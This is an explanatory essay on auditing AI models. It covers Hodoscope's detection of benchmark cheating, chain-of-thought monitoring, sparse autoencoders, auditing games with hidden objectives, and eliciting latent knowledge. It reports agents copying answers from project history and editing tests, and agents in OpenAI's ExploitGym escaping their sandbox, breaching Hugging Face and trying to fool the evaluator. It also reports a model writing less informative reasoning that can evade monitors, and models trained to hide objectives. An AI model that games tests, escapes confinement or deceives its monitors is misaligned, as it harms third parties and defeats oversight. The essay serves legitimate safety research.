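5. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
6. The map shows in red where a group has more actions than the others. A person opens some of those actions and decides whether they are a problem.

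The fifth step has a simple formula. If f_g(x) is the density of group g at a point x on the map, and there are K groups, the difference is

Δ_g(x) = f_g(x) − [sum of the other groups' densities at x]/(K − 1).

The tool can also suggest an order for reading the actions. It prioritises points with high Δ that are far from those already picked, so that the reader does not keep seeing the same trick.

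Hodoscope's new discovery concerned Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent must rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. On the map, the model MiniMax-M2.5 had an unusual cluster of actions in which it searched the project's history. The researchers opened some of them and saw the agent copying the original code from that history. They told the maintainers, who removed the history and ran the tests again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12 percentage points. MiniMax-M2.5 also took almost four times as long once it had to write the code itself.

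The tool also rediscovered two known kinds of cheating. ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. The differences included edits to the tests, code written for special cases, and hidden variables that tracked earlier calls so that contradictory tests would pass. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the tool found that the model iQuest-Coder was reading the official fixes, which an outdated setup had left in the project history.

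To measure the effort saved, Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Benchmark | Groups compared | Clear cheating, as a share of the suspect group's actions | First case in Hodoscope's order | First case in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 and 14 other models | 17.3% | 1st | 6th |
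| ImpossibleBench | Impossible and original tasks | 1.1% | 4th | 91st |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder and four other models | 3.3% | 3rd | 29th |

Commit0 is the most convincing of the three, because nobody had told the researchers that there was anything to find. Zhong and Raghunathan had helped to create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like. The comparison between groups contributed less than the idea behind the tool suggests. When the researchers left it out and started with the most crowded parts of the suspect group's own map, the first case still came 1st on Commit0 and 4th on SWE-bench, though it fell to 62nd on ImpossibleBench.

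Hodoscope mainly helps people notice unusual behaviour. A red cluster may be a cheat, a legitimate strategy or a harmless habit, and a person has to decide which. That was easy in these cases, because any programmer who sees an agent copy the answer from the project's history knows the agent was supposed to write it. A cluster of moves like AlphaGo's Move 37 would stand out just as clearly, but the reviewer still wouldn't know how to classify it.

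Some solutions would not stand out. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens when every group cheats equally often, and that a trick used in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster. If the language model that writes the summaries fails to identify what makes an action unusual, it may also describe the action as an ordinary edit, and the action will be plotted with the ordinary edits. Because the tool selects distinctive actions rather than a random sample, a reviewer who finds nothing cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

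Telling automated judges about known tricks does not always help them detect cheating. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to a judge's instructions. GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, became slightly better at separating cheating from honest work, but GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger one, became worse. With the threshold set so that it flagged 5% of honest runs as cheating, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on the listed tricks.

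### Reading the model's own reasoning

A model's chain of thought may show why it acted as it did. An external auditor who can read it may find an unintended method behind a correct answer, as with the stated rules in Beger and colleagues' puzzles. It can also help the auditor distinguish a model that fails a test on purpose from one that makes an honest mistake, even if both take the same actions.

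In July 2026 such text existed, but nobody read it in time. OpenAI was running ExploitGym with its usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, to measure what its models could do. Besides attacking their assigned targets, the agents escaped from their closed test environment, reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions, and broke into its systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.

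Anyone who saw agents using other people's credentials to look for the answers would have known, without needing new concepts, that OpenAI did not want this solution. People had noticed parts of the behaviour earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in May, and staff traced a security alert to the same board on June 27 but decided that the evaluation could continue.

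Reading the agents' reasoning would have helped. OpenAI reports that the models wrote quite openly about trying to trick the evaluator into thinking they had not cheated. When the company later reviewed the reasoning from training, it found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident, and that some of it had earned reward. OpenAI's monitoring of such text had focused on its employees' coding work, not on research like this. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible for behaviour this blatant, but OpenAI made the claim after it had learned what to look for. Learning what to look for also changed Claude's verdict on "git log".

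Reading the reasoning works only as long as models write down what matters. OpenAI tests this by asking a second model, the monitor, questions about what the first one did and comparing its answers with the known truth. In one type of test, OpenAI adds a hint to a task and asks the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. Monitors given the reasoning do much better than monitors given only the actions. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

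Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that left out the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests the gap largely closed when the researchers compared chains of equal length, but some differences remained. On impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to say that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI does not think this softer wording was necessarily deliberate. In one set of health questions, a change the researchers introduced shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the change and in which a reviewer would have seen nothing wrong.

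Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning far better than earlier models. OpenAI told models how to write it, for example by avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning ran to about a thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

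That example shows that the model did not need written reasoning to find the answer. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text, so it may be able to evade a monitor only on tasks it can do without writing anything down. But Astra can do a considerably wider range of such tasks than earlier models could. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage its systems secretly, a sensitive monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught nearly every attempt, though some attempts did not trigger the highest alarm level of the monitoring system used day to day.

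The company stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. But the drop in informative reasoning appeared in tests without that instruction.

Future models may write down even less. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which data passes through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can compute more between written words. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all. OpenAI is fairly sure that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Even so, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that auditors need techniques beyond the chain of thought, and it is now investigating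 monitors that read a model's activations.

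## Looking inside a model without knowing what to look for

An auditor can look inside a model to confirm a suspicion or to discover a fault that nobody suspects. Suppose a hospital is about to use a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, but the network relies on a small hospital tag that appears in some of the images. An auditor who suspects the tag can check whether a saliency map highlights it, while one who doesn't has to pick it out from everything else that affects the output. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether interpretability methods help an auditor who has no suspicion to check.

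### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues deliberately trained networks to have a fault, then examined whether explanations of those networks revealed it. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds from photographs. The researchers created each fault by adding a signal to the training images of one class. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They also used a pattern of stripes, which is easy to see like the tag, and a blurred background, which they class as non-visible.

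A network can ignore a signal in its training data, so the researchers checked whether each network had learned to rely on the signal. For each class that a signal had accompanied in training, they took images that lacked the signal and that the network assigned to a different class. They then added the signal and measured the proportion of images that the network switched to the signal's class, which they call the spurious score. They classified networks that scored above 0.85 as spurious, and networks that scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals as normal.

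They then applied three kinds of explanation to the trained networks. Feature attribution produces saliency maps, and they tried four versions of it. Concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as a clinical sign or a hospital tag. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. Three measures assessed how reliable the explanations were:

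| Measure | Explanations compared | A reliable method gives |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | The spurious network's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal one that marks only the signal | High similarity |
| Cause for concern | The spurious and normal networks' explanations of images without the signal | Low similarity |
| False alarm | The spurious and normal networks' explanations of images with the signal | Low similarity |

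For saliency maps, the similarity score was close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, known signal detection was 0.65 to 0.81, so the maps marked the tag for anyone who fed in a tagged image and knew where to look. But the false-alarm measure was also fairly high, at 0.51 to 0.68, because the maps tended to highlight the tag even in networks that ignored it. None of the four versions reliably revealed the blur. Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the spurious networks looked like the normal ones.

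The cause-for-concern results for saliency maps are harder to interpret. Three of the four versions scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on the hand X-rays, which is weak similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' scale. The maps of spurious and normal networks therefore differed even when the image had no tag. However, the maps of two normal networks might differ just as much, and an engineer inspecting a single model has no fault-free version to compare it with.

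The researchers also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). A randomly chosen group received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
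|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants had no warning, every kind of explanation lowered their rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, which is only the middle of the scale. The influential training images lowered the rating of the normal model by the same amount. Only participants who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested was effective when the user did not know the spurious signal.

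### Clues that a person cannot read

An explanation might contain a clue that people overlook. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the human user with a classifier. Their networks recognised simple geometric shapes, and the spurious signal was a small square, a stripe or random noise across the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the other 60.

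On one of the two sets of shapes, the classifier identified the spurious networks from their saliency maps with 98.7% to 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy for the other combinations of method, signal and dataset was between 57% and 89%. The near-perfect results held even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to a class the signal had never accompanied. Cardozo and colleagues remark that a person would see nothing obvious to use in such maps.

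This is good evidence that a hidden dependence leaves traces in explanations. It is weaker evidence that unknown signals can be detected, because for each signal the classifier first learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted into spurious and normal. A classifier that learned from networks relying on squares and stripes, then detected networks relying on noise, would come closer to helping an engineer who suspects nothing.

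### Hypotheses from a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders need no such labels. Let x be a model's activations at one point in a text. A typical sparse autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is much longer than x, and each of its entries is the strength of one feature. The matrix D turns the features back into an approximation x̂ of the original activations. Training adjusts W, b and D to make

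‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

as small as possible. The first term measures the error of the approximation. The second adds up the strengths of the features, weighted by a constant λ, and so favours descriptions that use only a few of them.

Nobody decides in advance what the features will represent, so one of them may correspond to something no auditor would have thought to test for. A person or a language model reads the passages where a feature is strongest and guesses what they have in common, which gives the auditor a hypothesis to check.

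In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method on language models learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and betray one another. They fed transcripts of the games to another language model, Google's Gemma, and analysed its activations with a ready-made sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features. Strictly speaking, this is external inspection, because it doesn't examine the internals of the model that plays. They looked for features that became stronger or weaker over the course of training, had a language model describe them, and grouped those with similar descriptions.

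One feature tracked duplicate messages, which were easy to explain because the reward function paid the agent 0.02 points for each message it sent in certain phases of the game. While following this up by hand, the researchers were surprised to find that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A second feature tracked these entries, and a simple text search confirmed both patterns. Yan and colleagues suggest that reward hacking can extend to similar actions that bring no reward. An auditor who searched only for behaviour that raises the score would have missed the duplicate diary entries.

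The features also distinguished a failed training run from a successful one earlier than the rewards did. The two runs' rewards matched until about the ninth step, but a feature for correctly ending a phase of the game already differed at the sixth.

A plausible feature can still mislead people. Yan and colleagues showed 32 volunteers pairs of short passages and asked which came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but one about the use of foreign languages lowered it by 28. Several of the passages contained no foreign language, so the hypothesis led people to look for something absent. A hypothesis about switching languages raised language models' accuracy on a similar task by 34 points. Three experts had earlier rated most of the grouped features as both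 clear and worth exploring, so an auditor cannot rely on those impressions alone.

### Features that other models lack

With hundreds of thousands of features, an auditor needs some way to choose which to read. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, narrow the choice by comparing the model under audit with models that researchers have already studied. They train one dictionary on the activations of four reference models at once. For any passage, this shared dictionary gives a list of feature strengths z. To audit a new model with activations h, they keep the dictionary fixed and fit only a matrix D that predicts h from z. The part that the shared features cannot predict is

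r = h − Dz.

A second sparse autoencoder, trained only on r, then lists features that are peculiar to the new model.

Wu and Che tested this on two open models, Mistral and Qwen. They trained versions of the models to promote an invented brand of dessert, to argue that the planets move in epicycles as Ptolemy thought, or to bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six test runs, a feature for the planted objective came first in the ranking. On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a method that compares two models. Suppressing the top features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none.

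The ranking favoured features that were stronger in transcripts where the model pursued the objective than in control transcripts, so somebody had already separated the two sets of transcripts. The auditors therefore had a good idea of where to look when the method found the right feature among thousands.

A finding about the ordinary version of Qwen is closer to discovery. The shared dictionary left 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained when Qwen was not one of the four reference models, compared with 53% when it was. An auditor could tell from that gap alone that there was something to find. When Wu and Che compared answers about politics with answers about other subjects, the leftover features included emergency powers, the suspension of news media during unrest, and arguments that put public order before individual rights. Suppressing these features cut the share of tested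 answers with law-and-order framing from 100% to 42%. Wu and Che had chosen politics as the subject, but they had not planted this framing.

Wu and Che acknowledge that the comparison cannot reveal anything that all the reference models share. Hodoscope's comparison of agents' actions has the same weakness. Developers often use similar data and rewards, so if a flaw in those rewards teaches every model the same unintended solution, that solution will be in the shared dictionary and look normal.

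### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and other teams try to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports a game about reward models, which learn to imitate human judgements and then score another model's answers during training. The organisers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models made these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, so Anthropic describes it as having a general objective to please reward models. The organisers also trained it never to reveal this objective.

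Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After exploring it freely, they received one example of its odd behaviour and had to explain the cause and list whatever else the model did for the same reason. Three teams succeeded, and their decisive step was finding the small set of training documents that described the 52 errors. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

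In the fastest team, one researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find those documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. The organisers later put the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search of the training data, which found the documents equally well. The team's result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the autoencoder had extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

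The autoencoder did better when the starting point was a symptom. If an auditor searches the training data with a recipe for a chocolate omelette, the search returns only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote such a recipe were about reward model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. An auditor would need this kind of search to find a fault that nobody can name, because it starts from an odd output. However, Anthropic says that the work does not establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice, and that there may not be a few documents that explain a real fault.

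People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat the game. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes only the known tests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and the other half from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then gave every model either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

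The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an audit succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Many varied openings of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
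| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's replies had to start with | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| A change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without examining the model's internals. They succeed partly because the models learned to hide their unusual behaviour only when replying as an assistant. One model gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. When asked to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent inferred the behaviour from this without help from any internal tool.

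Internal tools helped on some models. The agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts without help, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. On models with the stronger training against confessing, however, internal tools lowered the agent's success by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Some of the tools' output was misleading. For example, when the researchers altered models' activations to encourage honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those.

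The most instructive failure involved a model that wrote code to fit the known tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out a directly relevant feature, about the input and output formats of programming problems. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never identified the behaviour, even though one ordinary sentence could have described it. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one.

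### Turning activations into sentences

A tool that described activations in plain language might suggest what to look for. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to answer questions about the activations of another copy of the same model. They inserted the activations at marked places in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question. The oracle was trained on about a million examples of questions with known answers, such as what instructions the model had received, whether a review was positive, or which words came next.

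The researchers then tried the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. In another test, where the models followed encoded instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59% and 52%. In both tests, the researchers knew there was a secret and asked about it directly, so the results apply to cases where an auditor already has a suspicion to confirm.

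They also tried an open question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", on models trained to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after this training. An auditing agent using the oracle's answers could typically tell what subject the training covered, but not that anything was wrong. A better result may have been impossible, since most of these models behaved well on other subjects. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and do not express uncertainty.

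Oracles can learn only from questions that somebody can already answer, and may therefore learn to give the answer a person would expect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that mostly avoids the need for known answers. It uses two further copies of the model under study, one of them shortened:

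1. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description of it in words.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation ĥ.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser with −‖h − ĥ‖², so descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation become more likely.

Before this loop begins, both copies practise on summaries of texts that another Claude model has written, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

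FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The practice stage reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Nobody had planted this fault, but people had already noticed its effect in the model's answers, and they could easily tell that the data was faulty once they found it.

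The descriptions also suggested that Claude sometimes believed it was taking a test without saying so. The researchers could not check this directly, because nobody can observe what a model believes. But such descriptions were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and less common after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. In training transcripts of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, descriptions showed the model reasoning about how its work would be graded without writing that reasoning down. A monitor loses this kind of evidence when a chain of thought becomes shorter.

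Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model that tried to please reward models. Auditing agents with access to the descriptions were better at finding the root cause than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data. The one human team without that data had failed, but the two games were too different to compare closely.

The verbaliser also produces false descriptions. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, it may wrongly report that the text mentions a particular king. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring words, so they read the descriptions for repeated themes. This is sensible, but it makes surprising discoveries less likely, because a true and unexpected claim that appears only once looks the same as a false one.

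### What a description in words leaves out

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means the descriptions miss 20% to 40% of the variance. Some of what they miss may be unimportant, but variance is a poor guide to importance. Suppose the signal behind one kind of bad decision accounts for 0.1% of the variance in a model's activations. Leaving it out of the descriptions lowers FVE by at most 0.001, so training barely rewards the verbaliser for including it.

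Text also has limited capacity. A description of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 3,300 bits, while an activation of 5,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 80,000. Much of the difference may be noise or repetition, but the verbaliser still has to select what to keep, and it initially does so in the way a model summarises texts for people.

A new concept doesn't need its own word if existing words can describe it. Before 2016, someone could have described a shoulder hit on the fifth line without understanding why a Go player would choose it. But the bridge inspectors in the earlier example had a pattern with thousands of terms, and they could expect a description little more specific than "irregular vibration in a metal structure". That would be accurate but useless to them, because it wouldn't tell them what the pattern tracks.

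The verbaliser and the reconstructor could also develop a private code, which would be an unintended solution within a tool meant to find such solutions. The reward depends only on recovering the activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it does not require the text to be readable or to mean what it appears to mean. If an odd choice of words helped the reconstructor, training would reinforce it, and human readers would miss what it conveyed. The practice on summaries and a penalty for drifting away from ordinary writing make this less likely. There is also some evidence that the words carry their usual meaning. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme and made matching edits. When they added the resulting change to the model's activations, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

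Sparse autoencoders can find features without anyone having to name them, and an auditor can measure what happens when a feature is switched off. But auditors often discard the features that nobody can name. Yan and colleagues dropped those that a language model rated below 3 out of 5 for interest. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model check whether the features active at each point in a text shared a theme, and removed the points where they did not, reasoning that these were probably noise. Such filters make the output manageable, but they would probably also remove a solution built on concepts that people lack.

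### The trouble with planted behaviours

The main objection to auditing games is that the organisers could state the answer in a sentence before the game began. For example, "The model adds chocolate to please reward models" uses only concepts that the auditors already have. The auditors have to notice that something is wrong and pick the right description from many possible ones. They never have to describe something they lack the concepts for, and they hardly have to judge whether the planted behaviour is unwanted, because everyone knows that it is.

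AuditBench's results partly support the objection. Under the weaker training against confessing, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but made almost no difference for models that had learned it from demonstrations. The tools may work best when the model was trained on text that states the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that training for one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model, so faults that arise more diffusely could be harder to find.

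Defenders of these games can reply that nobody could grade the auditors without a known answer. An audit that finds nothing might mean that the model is sound or that the tools are poor, and only a planted fault can distinguish the two. Failures in the games are also informative, because an agent that misses a behaviour describable in one sentence, even with a relevant feature in front of it, is unlikely to do better with a behaviour that is harder to describe. Organisers can also make the games harder, as Sheshadri and colleagues did by using demonstrations and stronger training in secrecy. The same kinds of tool have also found things that nobody planted, including the duplicate diary entries, the answers in Russian and Qwen's political framing.

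That reply is convincing for faults that people could recognise but have not. All three unplanted findings were easy to describe once somebody had seen them, so they give little reason to expect success with a solution that people cannot recognise. Separately, cryptographic results show that some deliberately planted behaviours are undetectable by any efficient method, even with full access to the weights, but these results are not direct evidence about what ordinary training produces.

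A harder game could borrow from the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues relabelled photographs according to patterns that people cannot see. The organisers would train a model to react to such a pattern. They would know that the behaviour existed and which inputs triggered it, but neither they nor the auditors would have a verbal description of it. They could still grade the auditors by whether their account of the model predicts its answers to new images. This game would properly test whether auditors can describe such a behaviour, but not whether they can judge it to be unwanted, because the organisers would have decided that beforehand.

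## Getting a model to report what it knows and people do not

Overseers who cannot describe a model's method could still reject it if they knew its consequences, which the model may already have predicted. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report such facts in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They set the problem in an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves.

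### A diamond that may not be there

The SmartVault has so many sensors and machines that nobody knows how to operate them all, so an AI system chooses the actions. Its main part is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

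Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but anyone can see whether a video ends with the diamond on its pedestal. A video can end that way even after a theft, if the actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Such a plan is an unintended solution that scores as well as one that protects the diamond. More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would expose a sufficiently sophisticated plan.

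The predictor has to account for the tampering to work out what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Overseers ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and reject any plan if the answer is no. They do not need to know how the theft happened. The reporter could even attribute the diamond's unchanged appearance to chance, as long as its answer ruled out the ordinary explanation that nobody has touched the diamond.

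If this worked, the sceptic's third premise, that an inspector must describe the solution, would be false. These overseers only have to describe an outcome, in words they already have. The strong reading of the fourth premise would also be false, because they would not need the knowledge that the plan exploits.

However, a reporter can only pass on what the model represents. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but one sign they look for is a part of the computation that improves the model's predictions by reliably tracking a fact. The invented bridge model that relies on the length of a recording has no part that tracks the condition of the steel, so an honest reporter attached to it could not report whether a girder had cracked. Eliciting latent knowledge can help when a model represents facts its overseers don't know, but not when it uses a shortcut that doesn't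 require the relevant facts.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about scenarios simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly about harder ones. Christiano and colleagues explain what could go wrong by supposing that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. Learning the value of one variable can change the probabilities of the others.

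The two nets can divide up the same room differently. The people's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. There are then two ways to answer a question about the diamond:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the people's. It searches the points in space for the diamond, finds which of the people's places contains it, and reports that place.
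- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It then works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

The two reporters disagree only when the video would fool a person.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
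| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

Suppose the training data consists of 1,000 easy cases like those in the first two rows, all with correct labels. Both reporters score 1,000, so the labels don't favour the translator. If 20 of the labels are instead wrong because people made mistakes when they watched the videos, the simulator repeats those mistakes and still scores 1,000. The translator gives the true answers and scores 980, so training favours the simulator.

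A built-in preference for the translator might outweigh those errors. Suppose training minimises

E + λC,

where E is the number of answers that differ from the labels, C measures the reporter's complexity, and λ sets how much complexity counts. The translator wins if it is simpler than the simulator by more than 20/λ. But if the designers collect a million labels with the same 2% error rate, the translator differs from 20,000 of them, and its advantage in simplicity would have to be a thousand times as large. More data of the same quality would make the problem worse.

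Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage from mistakes in the labels. Training could penalise an answer only when people are confident it is wrong. An AI critic could point out how a label might be mistaken, so that people can leave out doubtful cases. Designers could also look for the few labels that most influence how the reporter answers hard questions, and check or discard them. Christiano and colleagues think bad labels are an easier problem than the tie that remains when every label is correct.

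### Attempts to break the tie

They test remedies through a game between a builder, who proposes a method for training the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the method would fail. One plausible counterexample is enough to defeat a proposal, because they want a method that keeps working however capable the model becomes. The counterexamples therefore show how a remedy could fail, but not that it would fail on an ordinary network.

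One remedy is to collect labels that are better than an observer's judgement. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulated this observer would be wrong, but one that simulated an observer who checks for all 100 flaws would be right. That second reporter would score perfectly in training and still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

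AI assistants could teach people the physics they need to label those attacks too. The breaker replies that predicting something may take much less computation than explaining it. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Training the second might take far more computation. The vault's AI could therefore have knowledge that no assistant trained with the same amount of computation could teach its overseers.

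Other remedies keep the same labels and penalise features that a simulator seems likely to have. One is a penalty on complexity, which favours the translator if a method of converting between the predictor's picture of the world and a person's is simpler than the person's whole picture. Christiano and colleagues construct a case where the simulator is simpler, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in the example see only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects that move or flicker in typical ways. A translator must contain the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, and the length of that description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, which grow more slowly, so it is simpler when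 the objects are large enough.

A penalty on computation relies on a different advantage of the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out, whereas the simulator has to reason from the video to a person's beliefs. This remedy fails if the training questions require only easy reasoning, because the simulator then needs a fixed amount of computation, while the translator may need more as the predictor gets larger. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this remedy than the earlier ones, since someone might find questions hard enough to preserve the translator's advantage.

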